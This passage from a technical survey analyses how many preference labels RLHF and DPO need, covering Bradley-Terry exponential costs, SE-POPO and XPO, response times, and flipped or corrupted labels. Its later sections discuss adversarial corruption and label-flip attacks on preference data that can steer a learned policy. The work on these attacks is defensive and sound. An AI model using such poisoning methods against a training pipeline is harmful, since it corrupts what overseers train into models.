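| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 0.0066 | 150 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 99.9955% | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 5 × 10⁸ |

This happens because the logistic function is almost flat when one response is much better than the other. Raising the gap from 5 to 10 changes the win probability by less than 0.7 percentage points. Suppose the better response wins 99.3% of 738 labels on one pair. With the error margin of 0.05 from the earlier example, its true win probability could be anything from 94.3% to 100%, so the labels identify the better response but show only that the gap is above 2.8. If it had won 50% of the labels, the same margin would have placed the gap between −0.2 and 0.2.

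Since a trajectory's reward range can grow in proportion to its length, doubling the number of steps can square e^R.

Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, find the same growth when the data are a person's choices of one action at a time. The person looks ahead, so each choice depends on the action's value, which is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. This value can reach H over H steps. Gumbel utility noise again makes the choice probabilities logistic. The bound on the squared error of the estimated choice probabilities falls as 1/n, with no exponential factor. The bound for the action values has an extra factor of H²e^(2H), because the proof has to convert probabilities back into values.

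### Why finer proofs pay 1/γ

Part of the factor 1/γ² comes from the tail condition. For a single pair, the error in the estimated gap is roughly the error in the observed share divided by the slope of the link. The share has variance p(1 − p)/n and the logistic function has slope p(1 − p), so the variance of the estimated gap is about 1/(n × slope). Hoeffding's lemma replaces the p(1 − p) in the variance with 1/4, which gives 1/(4n × slope²). At a gap of 10, the true variance of a label is 0.000045, so 1/4 is about 5,500 times too large.

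A better variance proxy recovers little of this. The smallest valid proxy for a label at gap Δ is tanh(Δ/2)/(2Δ), which is 0.05 at a gap of 10, still 1,100 times the variance. The proxy has to be this large because the label is almost 1 away from its mean on the rare occasions when the worse response wins. Bernstein's inequality handles rare events better because it uses the variance and the largest possible deviation separately. Proofs that reach 1/γ use such inequalities.

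With many pairs, the finer argument weights each pair by its own slope. Let J be the average of σ′(θ\*·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ, which is the curvature of the loss at the true weights θ\*. If the model is correct, the gradient at θ\* has covariance J/n, so its squared norm under J⁻¹ is of order d/n. Then ΔᵀJΔ is at most of order d/n. Since J is at least γΣ, the squared error ‖Δ‖²_Σ is at most of order d/(γn).

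The argument also works only if the curvature at the estimate is close to the curvature at the true parameter. To show this, Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes (2020), in *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, use a property called self-concordance. The second derivative of the logistic function is never larger in absolute value than its slope, so moving a reward difference by 1 changes the slope by a factor of at most e. This property helps only when the estimate is already fairly close to the true parameter, so theorems of this type require a minimum sample size or add a second term that still contains 1/γ.

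### Infinite estimates from one-sided data

Without a limit on R, γ can be arbitrarily close to zero, which makes the guarantee vacuous. Maximum likelihood would also give no finite estimate of the reward gap when one response wins every comparison.

This happens often. With a true gap of 5, the better response wins 100 comparisons in a row with probability 0.9933¹⁰⁰, or about 51%.

| Wins by the worse response in 100 comparisons | Probability at a true gap of 5 | Estimated gap |
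|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | Infinite |
| 1 | 34% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 11% | 3.9 |
| 3 or more | 3% | 3.5 or less |

Any finite estimate from 100 labels is below the true reward gap. To have a 95% chance of seeing the worse response win at least once, the analyst needs about 450 comparisons at a gap of 5 and 66,000 at a gap of 10.

Restricting the search to gaps of at most R makes the estimate finite, but after 100 straight wins the estimate equals R, whether the analyst assumes 6 or 20. The labels rule out gaps below 3.5 with 95% confidence but set no upper limit, so the upper limit comes entirely from the assumed R.

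Other estimators have the same problem. Suppose the true gap is either 20 or 40 and people make a million comparisons. In both cases, the chance that the worse response ever wins is about 0.2% or less. The analyst almost certainly sees a million identical labels, and any estimate based on them is wrong by at least 10 for one of the two gaps. The same argument applies to any sample size if the gaps are large enough, so without a limit on the gap, no finite number of labels guarantees any level of accuracy. If the gap is at most R, then by the same reasoning, distinguishing a gap of R from a gap of R − 1 takes on the order of e^R labels.

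The problem does not affect a choice between these two responses alone, because the labels make the better one obvious. The size of the reward gap matters when outcomes are uncertain, as in Wang, Liu and Jin's example with three outcomes. It also matters when several prompts share reward weights, because an error in a weight learned from one pair can change the ranking of another pair.

### Why the compared pairs matter

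With many features, the counterpart of a one-sided sample is linear separation, which means that some nonzero weight vector gives every chosen response at least as high a reward as the rejected one. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, explain that if the feature differences span all d dimensions, a finite estimate exists exactly when the data are not separated.

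Strong preferences and large numbers of features both make separation likely. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) describes the limit in which the numbers of features and labels grow together. If the labels are coin flips, a finite estimate exists only when there are fewer than half as many features as labels. Stronger preferences lower this threshold.

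The distribution of the compared pairs determines whether the error bound grows exponentially with B, the size of the true weight vector. Chardon and colleagues measure error by the excess logistic loss, which is how much worse the fitted model predicts new labels than the true model does. They review a bound of order e^(cB)·d/n for sub-Gaussian features, where c is a constant. For normally distributed features, an earlier result by Ostrovskii and Bach replaces the exponential with B³ if the sample is large enough, and Chardon and colleagues improve the polynomial further. They also state that some exponential dependence on B is unavoidable if the features are only known to be sub-Gaussian.

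For example, suppose the two responses in each pair differ in only one feature, by 1 or −1, and that feature has weight B. Every pair then has a reward gap of B, and the worse response probably never wins in the labels until the sample size is around e^B. If the feature difference is standard normal instead, roughly 0.8/B of the pairs have a gap below 1. For B = 10 that is 8% of the data, and the weight can be estimated from those pairs.

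The feature in the bad case is already bounded, which is the strictest tail condition, so assuming lighter tails cannot remove the exponential. The data must instead include enough close comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) similarly uses a bound for neural networks to recommend comparing responses that are relatively close in reward, because the function that converts probabilities into rewards diverges near 0 and 1.

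### How the tail of the utility noise sets the cost

The exponential cost also depends on the choice model. For a link function F, one comparison at gap Δ carries Fisher information

I(Δ) = F′(Δ)² / (F(Δ)(1 − F(Δ)))

about the gap. In large samples, the maximum likelihood estimate from n comparisons has variance of about 1/(n·I(Δ)). For the logistic link, I(Δ) is just the slope, which is why 1/γ appears in the finer bounds. The table uses the standard form of each link.

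| Link | Information at gap 2 | At gap 5 | At gap 10 | Comparisons for a standard error of 1 at gap 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.13 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻²² | 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| Logistic | 0.10 | 0.0066 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 22,000 |
| Cauchy | 0.032 | 0.0025 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,100 |

The worse response wins only when the difference in utility noise exceeds the reward gap. At a gap of 10, this almost never happens with normal noise but happens about 3% of the time with Cauchy noise, often enough to estimate the gap from how frequently the worse response wins. At a true gap of 5, the chance that 100 comparisons all favour the better response is 99.997% under the normal link, 51% under the logistic link and 0.15% under the Cauchy link.

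Rescaling all three links to the same slope at zero does not change their order by information at gap 10, so the different spreads of the standard forms do not explain the result. After rescaling, the information at that gap is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for the normal link and 4 × 10⁻⁴ for the Cauchy link.

For a large gap Δ, the information under the Cauchy link is close to 1/(πΔ³), so the number of comparisons needed to learn a gap of R grows like R³. Under a Student-t link with ν degrees of freedom, it grows like R^(ν+2). The exponential in the Bradley-Terry bounds comes from the exponential tail of Gumbel noise. Heavier-tailed utility noise makes large gaps easier to learn, even though heavier tails usually make statistical problems harder.

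The analyst must know the link, because if the worse response wins 3% of comparisons, the reward gap is 10 under the Cauchy link but only 3.4 under the logistic one. The proof for linear rewards also relies on the logistic loss being convex. The negative log-likelihood under a Cauchy link is not convex and can have several local minima, so a guarantee for it needs a different argument.

### Comparing the policy with a weak opponent

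An online algorithm can choose its comparisons, so it can try to avoid uninformative ones. Early methods for language models did not fully exploit this. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) study XPO, which draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. XPO adds a bonus that encourages unfamiliar responses to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. Their bound on the policy's shortfall contains a factor of e^(2R), so the number of labels the guarantee requires grows like e^(4R). They call exponential dependence on the reward range "an intrinsic feature" of the Bradley-Terry model and note that all earlier guarantees have it.

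*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Mingyu Chen, Yiding Chen et al., 2025) treats it as an open question whether any online algorithm can remain efficient when the reward range is large. The paper attributes the exponential dependence on that range to comparing responses against a fixed reference policy. Suppose the reference policy's response has reward 0, the current policy's has 8 and the best has 10. Against the reference response, the current one wins 99.97% of the time and the best one 99.995%, and detecting that difference takes thousands of labels. In a direct comparison, the best response beats the current one 88% of the time, which takes far fewer labels to detect.

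The KL penalty can add another exponential factor. With Bradley-Terry labels, the regret bounds of Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both contain exp(2/τ)/τ. XPO's bound avoids this factor, and Xie and colleagues prove that doing so requires deliberate exploration. In their example, there are two possible responses, and the reference policy almost never produces the better one. Online DPO has no exploration bonus, so it rarely sees that response. With constant probability, it stays at least 1/8 below the best penalised value for exp(1/(8τ))/2 rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at τ = 0.01.

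### SE-POPO and its improving opponent

Mingyu Chen and colleagues replace the fixed opponent with one that improves. They call the policy that supplies the second response the sampler, and their algorithm is called SE-POPO. It works as follows:

1. Start with the reference policy as the sampler.
2. For T rounds, draw one response from the current policy and one from the sampler, collect a label and refit the policy.
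3. Make the average of the policies from those rounds the new sampler.
4. Run about R such stages and return the policy from the last one.

The refit in the second step adds a bonus for rewards under which the policy would beat the sampler more often, whereas earlier methods favor a high estimated value. This bonus lets the proof work with win probabilities throughout a stage. The proof bounds the total shortfall from the best policy's win probability against the sampler by a term of order √(dT) plus a term for the KL penalty. It does not yet have to convert win probabilities into rewards, so γ does not appear.

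Their Lemma 4.1 makes the conversion. Let y\* be the best response, y any other response and y′ the sampler's response. If r(y) − r(y′) is at most 1, then

r(y\*) − r(y) ≤ 20R · [P(y\* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)]

The factor 20R replaces 1/γ. When the reward of y exceeds that of y′ by at most 1, y beats y′ with probability below 3/4. The proof then has three cases. In the first, the best response y\* beats y′ with probability above 4/5, so the bracket is at least 1/20, and the inequality holds because no reward gap exceeds R. In the second, y beats y′ with probability below 9/20. The bracket is at least 1/20 here too, because y\* always beats y′ with probability at least 1/2. In the remaining case, both reward differences lie between −1/2 and 3/2. The logistic function has a slope of more than 1/20 there, so a small difference in win probability implies a small difference in reward.

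The lemma applies only when y is at most 1 better than the sampler's response, but the first sampler may be R worse than the best policy. Repeating the stages closes this larger gap. Suppose the sampler's response is 6 below the best response, so the best response would beat it 99.75% of the time. After enough rounds, the new policy beats the sampler's response almost as often. A response that is only 1 better wins just 73% of the time, so most of the new policy's responses must be more than 1 better. Each stage therefore brings the sampler at least about 1 closer to the best response, and after about R stages most of its responses are within 1 of the best.

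The proof adds up the errors over the stages. Ignoring logarithms, each stage fails to make this progress on a fraction of responses of order R√(d/T). Over R stages the fraction grows to R²√(d/T), and each failure can lower the reward by up to R, so the final shortfall is of order R³√(d/T). Setting this equal to ε gives T of order dR⁶/ε² labels per stage and dR⁷/ε² labels in total, times the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions.

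R⁷ grows polynomially, but it can still be large. At R = 5 it is about 78,000, compared with 23,000 for 1/γ². At R = 10 it is 10⁷, about 50 times smaller than 1/γ². R⁷ becomes smaller than 1/γ as well once R is above roughly 21. These figures compare only the factors that depend on R, as the theorems also differ in their constants and settings.

### What the SE-POPO theorem assumes

SE-POPO still assumes that rewards lie in a finite range, and the analyst must know that range because it determines the number of stages. It also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the set of candidate rewards contains the true one, and that the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference policy is bounded. If the best policy always gives one particular response, this divergence is the natural logarithm of one over that response's probability under the reference policy. The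 divergence is 13.8 for a probability of one in a million and infinite for a probability of zero, so the condition allows the response to be rare under the reference policy but not impossible.

The most restrictive condition is that the preference probabilities must be linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. Zhu and colleagues instead assume that rewards are linear. The logistic function of a linear reward is generally not linear in the same features, so d can be very different in the two theorems.

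An appendix by Mingyu Chen and colleagues replaces linearity with a general measure, d, of how often predictions can be accurate on past pairs and wrong on a new one. The resulting bound, of order dR⁷/ε², is polynomial in R when d is fixed, but d may itself depend on R. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) cites a 2025 lower bound by Bakhtiari and others showing that a closely related measure, the standard eluder dimension, must grow with 1/γ in generalised linear models. These models include Bradley-Terry labels with linear rewards, so in that setting an exponential dependence on R could reappear in d.

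### The sampler experiment

Mingyu Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the opponent by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with iterative DPO, using labels from a reward model. In one version, both responses came from the current policy, and in the other, the second response came from the initial model.

| Source of the second response | Iteration | Win rate against the initial model | Average reward, as printed |
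|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 2 | 86.95% | −3.35 |
| Initial model | 2 | 86.83% | −4.09 |
| Current policy | 3 | 91.24% | −2.63 |
| Initial model | 3 | 89.44% | −0.02 |

The two average rewards for iteration 3 are probably swapped. As printed, the version with the weak opponent improves far more, from −4.09 to −0.02, yet according to the accompanying text its reward distribution hardly changed between these iterations. In the paper's main results, iterative DPO with both responses from the current policy has an average reward of −0.02 at iteration 3, with a win rate of 91.30%.

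With the two values exchanged, the results fit the theory. The average reward rises by 3.33 when both responses come from the current policy and by 1.46 when one comes from the initial model, while the win rates stay close. A policy that beats a weak opponent nine times in ten has little room to raise its win rate, even if its responses could still be much better. The 1.8-point difference in final win rates is weak evidence by itself, since Xie and colleagues report that separate training runs in a similar setup can differ by 3 to 4 points.

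The main experiments do not test the staged sampler. The implementation of SE-POPO draws both responses from the current policy in all three iterations, so it differs from DPO only in the exploration bonus, which is zero in the third iteration. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses, the length-adjusted scores are 40.1 for SE-POPO, 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for DPO. The researchers tuned the bonus size for SE-POPO and XPO on AlpacaEval, which may favour both methods over DPO there. On new prompts from the training distribution, the win rates are 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. None of the experiments varies the reward range, so they provide no direct evidence about how the number of labels grows with R.

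### Regret bounds and their waiting times

Another group of results still depends on 1/γ, but only in an early phase of learning. Ben Yahmed and colleagues study bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks options without affecting what happens next. In their version, the learner picks two options per round and sees a Bradley-Terry label, and regret measures the average shortfall of the two. Their algorithm, GINOP, picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between them. Pairing an option with itself gets no bonus, which encourages the algorithm to pick informative pairs.

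As learning proceeds, both options approach the best one, and the reward gap between them approaches zero, where the logistic function has its largest slope, 1/4. For linear rewards, regret is of order 2d√T + κd³ up to logarithms, where κ is the largest value of 1/slope over all pairs, about e^R. Earlier algorithms for this problem had regret of order κd√T. The leading term of the new bound matches a lower bound of order d√T, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that preferences can be as statistically efficient as direct rewards.

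That conclusion concerns very long runs. With d = 10 and a range of 10, κd³ is about 22 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the √T term exceeds this only after about 10¹² rounds. Regret cannot exceed 10 per round, so the bound provides no information for the first two million rounds. Actual performance may be better. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than earlier methods, except for one kernel-based method that performed similarly and whose guarantee also avoids κ.

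Abeille and colleagues explain the early phase for a related problem, in which the learner tries one option at a time and sees success or failure. Some options almost always fail, so trying one adds a lot of regret and reveals little. Their algorithm's long-run regret is of order d√(T/κ\*), where 1/κ\* is the link's slope at the best option, and they prove a matching lower bound. A flat link near the best option lowers regret because regret counts lost successes, and a change in reward there barely affects the success rate. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) extends the matching bounds to more than two outcomes. With preferences, regret counts lost reward, so a flat link does not have this benefit.

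The early phase can be unavoidable. Abeille and colleagues describe a 2019 construction by Dong, Ma and Van Roy in which κ can be arbitrarily large compared with the number of rounds, T. For some sets of options, no algorithm's regret then grows more slowly than T. For more favourable sets, Dong, Ma and Van Roy prove regret of order √T that does not depend on κ. Regret therefore depends on whether the available options include informative ones, as well as on the reward range.

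### Response times as a second signal

Labels from pairs with very unequal rewards carry little information, but the time people take to answer may carry more. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two barriers, each corresponding to a choice. Evidence drifts at a rate equal to the reward gap, so people decide faster when the gap is large. The method combines choices and response times into a continuous signal and estimates the reward by linear regression.

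In a simple version of the model, with unit noise and barriers at −1/2 and 1/2, choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the average decision time at gap Δ is tanh(Δ/2)/(2Δ). Raising the gap from 5 to 10 reduces this average from 0.099 to 0.050 time units, while the win probability hardly changes. The Fisher information about the gap from a choice and its decision time together equals the average decision time. At a gap of 10, this is 0.05, about 1,100 times the information from the choice alone. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap would be about 0.45 using choices and times, compared with about 15 using choices alone.

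These figures assume that the diffusion model is correct and that the analyst knows the barriers. The recorded time also includes reading and pressing a key. For long language-model responses, reading may take up most of the recorded time, and an error in subtracting the reading time would matter most for large gaps, where the decision is fastest. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that response times cost almost nothing to collect, and that the earlier work covers only linear rewards and algorithms that choose their own queries.

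Unlike preference labels, decision times have no upper limit. In the diffusion model, their tail falls exponentially, so they are sub-exponential but not sub-Gaussian. A proof that uses them directly therefore needs an explicit tail condition.

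## Proofs for labels that are flipped, corrupted or produced by another model

The proof for linear rewards needs independent labels with the means that the Bradley-Terry model gives them, and both conditions can fail while every label stays bounded. To see the effect of a wrong mean, write each residual as bᵢ + Wᵢ, where bᵢ is the error in the label's mean and Wᵢ has mean zero. The earlier argument about the gradient then gives

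‖Δ‖_Σ ≤ (2/γ) · (root mean square of the bᵢ + sampling error)

The sampling error shrinks like √(d/n), but the first term stays the same however many labels people provide. A theorem about bad labels must either remove the bᵢ, which requires knowing how the labels went wrong, or include an error as large as the first term.

### Random flips at a known rate

If every pair has the same flip rate η, a response that wins with probability p has a recorded win probability of η + (1 − 2η)p, by the earlier formula. This differs from one half by (1 − 2η)(p − 1/2), so flips shrink the signal, p − 1/2, by a factor of 1 − 2η.

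An analyst who knows η can recover p by subtracting η from the recorded share and dividing by 1 − 2η. The division magnifies the sampling error, so the same accuracy requires 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. The last column applies this factor to the earlier example, in which 738 clean labels estimate p to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

| Flip rate η | Remaining signal, 1 − 2η | Multiplier, 1/(1 − 2η)² | Labels needed |
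|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 738 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1,153 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2,050 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 | 18,445 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 100 | 73,778 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Infinite | No number is enough |

For large reward gaps, the multiplier understates how many extra labels are needed. A clean label on a pair with a gap of 5 carries Fisher information of 0.0066 about the gap. A flip rate of 0.1 reduces this to 0.0003, so the analyst needs 22 times as many labels instead of the 1.6 times that the multiplier gives. The worse response genuinely wins only about 0.7% of these comparisons, and flips make it appear to win about another 10%, with no way to tell the two apart. At a gap of 10, the factor is about 3,100. The finer proofs, whose bounds scale with 1/γ instead of 1/γ², lose their advantage because with flips the variance of a label never falls below η(1 − η).

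### The bias from ignoring flips

Fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to flipped labels gives an estimate that converges to the wrong reward. With a true gap of 5 and a flip rate of 0.1, the better response wins 89.5% of recorded comparisons instead of 99.3%, and the fitted gap tends to ln(0.895/0.105), or about 2.1. A true gap of 10 becomes about 2.2, close to the upper limit of ln(0.9/0.1) for a single pair. Small gaps shrink proportionally less, with a gap of 1 becoming 0.78.

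The fitted rewards preserve the order of any two responses that people compare directly, but they can still lead to a bad decision because some reward gaps shrink more than others. Suppose three outcomes have rewards 0, 4 and 10, and people compare the second and third only with the first. An even chance of 0 or 10 is worth 5, which is better than a certain 4. The fitted rewards are 0, 2.05 and 2.20, so the gamble appears to be worth only 1.1, less than the 2.05 for the certain outcome.

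### Corrected losses

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the loss so that flips cancel on average. If ℓ is the usual loss for a recorded label and ℓ′ is the loss for the opposite label, their corrected loss is

((1 − η)ℓ − ηℓ′) / (1 − 2η)

Let a be the loss for the person's actual choice and b the loss for the opposite choice. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − η, so the expected numerator is (1 − η)((1 − η)a − ηb) + η((1 − η)b − ηa). The b terms cancel, leaving (1 − 2η)a. Dividing by the denominator, 1 − 2η, gives a, so the corrected loss equals the clean loss on average.

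For the logistic loss, *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) simplifies the correction to replacing each label z with (z − η)/(1 − 2η), where η is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 0.1 the labels 0 and 1 become −0.125 and 1.125, and at 0.45 they become −4.5 and 5.5. The new labels have the same mean as the unflipped labels and lie in an interval of length 1/(1 − 2η). By Hoeffding's lemma their variance proxy is 1/(4(1 − 2η)²), and the rest of the proof for linear rewards is unchanged. Chowdhury and colleagues accordingly obtain an error bound with an extra factor of 1/(1 − 2η). For neural networks their bound also has a term that more labels do not remove.

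Correcting the loss for flipped labels does not remove the need to limit the reward range. If the recorded share of wins for a single pair reaches 1 − η, where η is the flip rate, no finite reward gap minimizes the corrected loss. With a true reward gap of 5, a flip rate of 0.1 and 100 labels, this happens about half the time.

Conservative DPO, a popular alternative, adds ηℓ′ where the robust version subtracts it, which amounts to flipping the labels a second time. In the example with a gap of 5, the fitted gap tends to 1.5, which is further from the truth than the 2.1 reached without any correction. The method may still help against overfitting, but it does not remove the bias.

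All of this depends on the flip rate. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theorems that the learner knows it, and they suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. When the gap is large, a small error in the assumed flip rate can greatly change the estimated gap. If the true gap is 5 and the true flip rate is 10%, an analyst who assumes 8% gets a gap of 3.5, one who assumes 10.5% gets 7.7, and one who assumes 11% gets no finite estimate. Labels on a single pair cannot identify the flip rate, because a gap of 5 with 10% flips and a gap of 2.1 with no flips produce the same share of wins. Looking for suspicious labels doesn't help either, because the worse response sometimes wins without a flip, and that label looks just like a flipped one. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that an automatic tool flagged 39% of the labels in the public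 dataset HH-RLHF, but that figure is the share of doubtful labels, not an estimate of the flip rate.

The analyst does know the flip rate in some cases, for example when labels are flipped to protect privacy. Under randomised response, software reverses each label with a fixed probability before anyone stores it, so that no record proves what a person preferred. With a privacy parameter of 1, which limits the ratio of the two label probabilities to e, the flip rate is 27% and the number of labels needed rises by a factor of 4.7. Zhou and colleagues treat this as the same problem as random flips. They prove that the policy's shortfall shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2), improving on the general rate of n^(−1/4) that Chowdhury and colleagues had shown for the same method.

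### Flip rates that vary between pairs

Errors are probably more common on some pairs, such as pairs of long answers, than on others. Classification theory has two standard conditions for this case. In that theory, a label is wrong if it favours the worse response, whether the person chose it or a later error produced it. Let w be the probability that a given pair's label is wrong.

The Massart condition requires w to stay below one half by a fixed margin on every pair. Ordinary Bradley-Terry labels violate it even without flips, because w approaches one half as the reward gap approaches zero. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) states the condition for comparisons and makes the same objection to it.

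The Tsybakov condition allows pairs with w near one half as long as they are rare. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses a version in which the share of pairs with w within t of one half is at most a constant times t^(α/(1 − α)), for some α between 0 and 1. Larger values of α mean fewer pairs near a tie. If Bradley-Terry reward gaps are spread smoothly around zero, the share of pairs within t of a tie is proportional to t, which corresponds to α = 1/2. Flipping labels changes only the constant, provided the flip rates stay below a fixed limit that is less than one half.

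The conditions determine how fast a learner can find the right order. The excess error is how much more often the learned rule disagrees with a recorded label than the best rule does. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the optimal excess error under the Tsybakov condition is of order (d/n)^(1/(2 − α)), closing a logarithmic gap that had been open for about twenty years. *Label Noise* (2024) gives the Massart rate as d/(nh), where h is the smallest value of 1 − 2w. For linear rewards, d is the number of features. The table leaves out constants and the dependence on δ.

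| Condition | Excess error | Labels for an excess error of 0.01 with d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (d/n)^(1/2) | 1,000,000 |
| Tsybakov with α = 1/2 | (d/n)^(2/3) | 100,000 |
| Massart with w at most 0.4 | 5d/n | 50,000 |

Both faster rates require the best rule to be in the set that the learner searches. They also apply to methods that minimise the number of wrong orderings, which can be computationally hard, whereas reward models minimise the logistic loss. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) shows that the excess ordering error can in general be as large as the square root of the excess loss, but that under the Massart condition the relation becomes linear once the excess loss is small. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses a Tsybakov-type condition on people's preferences to sharpen a regret bound for neural reward models.

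In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) prove that if the distribution function of the noise is continuous at zero, as in the Bradley-Terry model, no method learns to predict the better response efficiently for every distribution of pairs. This is consistent with these rates because Ge and colleagues count every wrong ordering equally, whereas the excess error gives little weight to near ties, and all the pairs in their proof are nearly tied. With a reward gap of 0.001, for example, a majority vote needs about 11 million labels to be right with 95% confidence, but choosing the wrong response loses only 0.001 in reward. Under a Tsybakov condition and a well-behaved distribution of features, they too prove that a polynomial number of labels is enough.

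Neither condition prevents uneven flips from distorting a Bradley-Terry fit. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 5.5, 5 and 0, and people compare A with C and B with C, but not A with B. If the flip rate is 0.4 on the first pair and zero on the second, the fitted gaps tend to 0.4 and 5, and the model ranks B far above A. This happens even though both flip rates are below one half and the majority label is correct for both compared pairs. The flips shrink the fitted gap between A and C, and the learner has to use the sizes of the two gaps to rank A against B.

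### Flip rates above one half

When the flip rate η exceeds one half, 1 − 2η is negative and most recorded labels favour the worse response. At a flip rate of 0.7, a true gap of 5 becomes a fitted gap of −0.83, and more labels only reduce the uncertainty around that wrong value. This can happen in one region even when the overall flip rate is low. If 5% of pairs have a flip rate of 0.7 and the rest have none, the average is 3.5%, and a correction based on that average leaves the order reversed for the 5%.

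An analyst cannot detect the problem from the labels alone, because a gap of 5 with a flip rate of 0.7 gives the same label distribution as a gap of −5 with a flip rate of 0.3. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst needs something else, such as trusted labels in that region or an assumption that rewards vary in the same way across regions.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, take the second route. They predict the flip rate of each pair from the lengths of the responses, how probable the language model finds them, and the estimated rewards. They then fit the recorded labels with the probability (1 − η)p + η(1 − p), using the predicted η for each pair. The resulting update equals the ordinary DPO update multiplied by

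(1 − 2η)p / ((1 − 2η)p + η)

where p is the model's probability for the recorded winner. The multiplier is zero at η = 1/2, so the method ignores such pairs, and negative above one half, so it learns from the reverse of the label.

Xu and colleagues prove that this loss leads to the same preference probabilities as clean data if the flip model is accurate. They also prove that the flip model converges quickly if the preference probabilities are already accurate. Neither theorem covers learning both from scratch. Because of the symmetry between 0.7 and 0.3, a poor starting point could lead the method to treat flipped labels as correct. In practice, they train the language model briefly first, then use it to guide the flip model.

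### Adversarial corruption of a fraction of the labels

An adversary does not flip at random. In the model of Zhou and colleagues, the adversary inspects the whole dataset and then sets up to a fraction c of the labels to any value. Each change moves a residual by at most 1, so the root mean square of the bᵢ is at most √c. The inequality at the start of this section then gives an error of order

√c/γ + (1/γ)·√((d + log(1/δ))/n)

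which matches their theorem apart from its regularisation term. The first term remains at any sample size.

The square root reflects poor coverage. Suppose a fraction c of the pairs provides the only evidence about one weight. The adversary can rewrite all of those labels and make the estimate of that weight arbitrary. An error of 1 in that weight contributes √c to ‖Δ‖_Σ. In the four-action example of Zhu and colleagues, changing a single label would be enough to do this. If the feature differences vary in every direction, with a smallest variance of ξ, the adversary has no such weak point, and Zhou and colleagues bound the error in the weights by a term of order c/(γξ), plus sampling error.

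No method can guarantee an error below about c/γ, even on a single pair. Reward gaps of 1.9 and 2.1 give win probabilities of 87.0% and 89.1%. An adversary who controls 1.1% of the labels can make the observed win rate 88.0% in both cases, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.1 in one of them. Larger gaps can be distorted by changing fewer labels. With a gap of 5, the adversary can erase every win of the worse response by changing 0.7% of the labels, and the estimate then rises to the upper limit the analyst has assumed.

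Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let the adversary alter the trajectories as well as the labels. Their method repeatedly discards the fraction c of examples that are least probable under the current reward estimate, then refits the reward. On clean data, this removes valid examples. If every pair has a reward gap of 5 and c is 1%, for instance, the method discards every example in which the worse response won. The guarantee for the final policy depends on coverage.

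| Coverage condition in Mandal and colleagues | Loss that remains with unlimited data | Value of the c term at c = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Data vary in every direction | Nearly proportional to c | About 0.01 |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | Proportional to √c | 0.1 |
| Low relative condition number | Proportional to c^(1/4) | 0.32 |

The last two conditions concern only how well the data cover a target policy. All three bounds also contain factors for the numbers of features and steps. Zhou and colleagues report that the first bound originally lacked a factor of 1/γ because of an error in the proof. The July 2026 version has a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the trajectory features.

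Correcting for random flips can make deliberate corruption worse. If the adversary acts after randomised response with flip rate η, the correction turns a change of 1 in a label into a change of 1/(1 − 2η), and the remaining error grows by the same factor, which is 5 when η is 0.4. The error does not grow by this factor if the adversary acts before randomised response. Zhou and colleagues prove upper bounds that differ in this way.

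In online learning, the effect of a fixed number of bad labels on average regret shrinks to zero as the number of episodes grows. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, judge a policy by its average result in the worst fraction q of outcomes. Their regret bound over K episodes with F flipped labels has a clean term proportional to √(K/q) plus a corruption term proportional to F/q. For a million episodes and the worst 10% of outcomes, the corruption term is smaller than the clean term up to about 300 flips. If F is a constant fraction of K, average regret no longer goes to zero. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker with a limited number of flips who wants the learner to adopt a particular policy, a case that earlier work on offline data had largely left open.

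### The wrong link function

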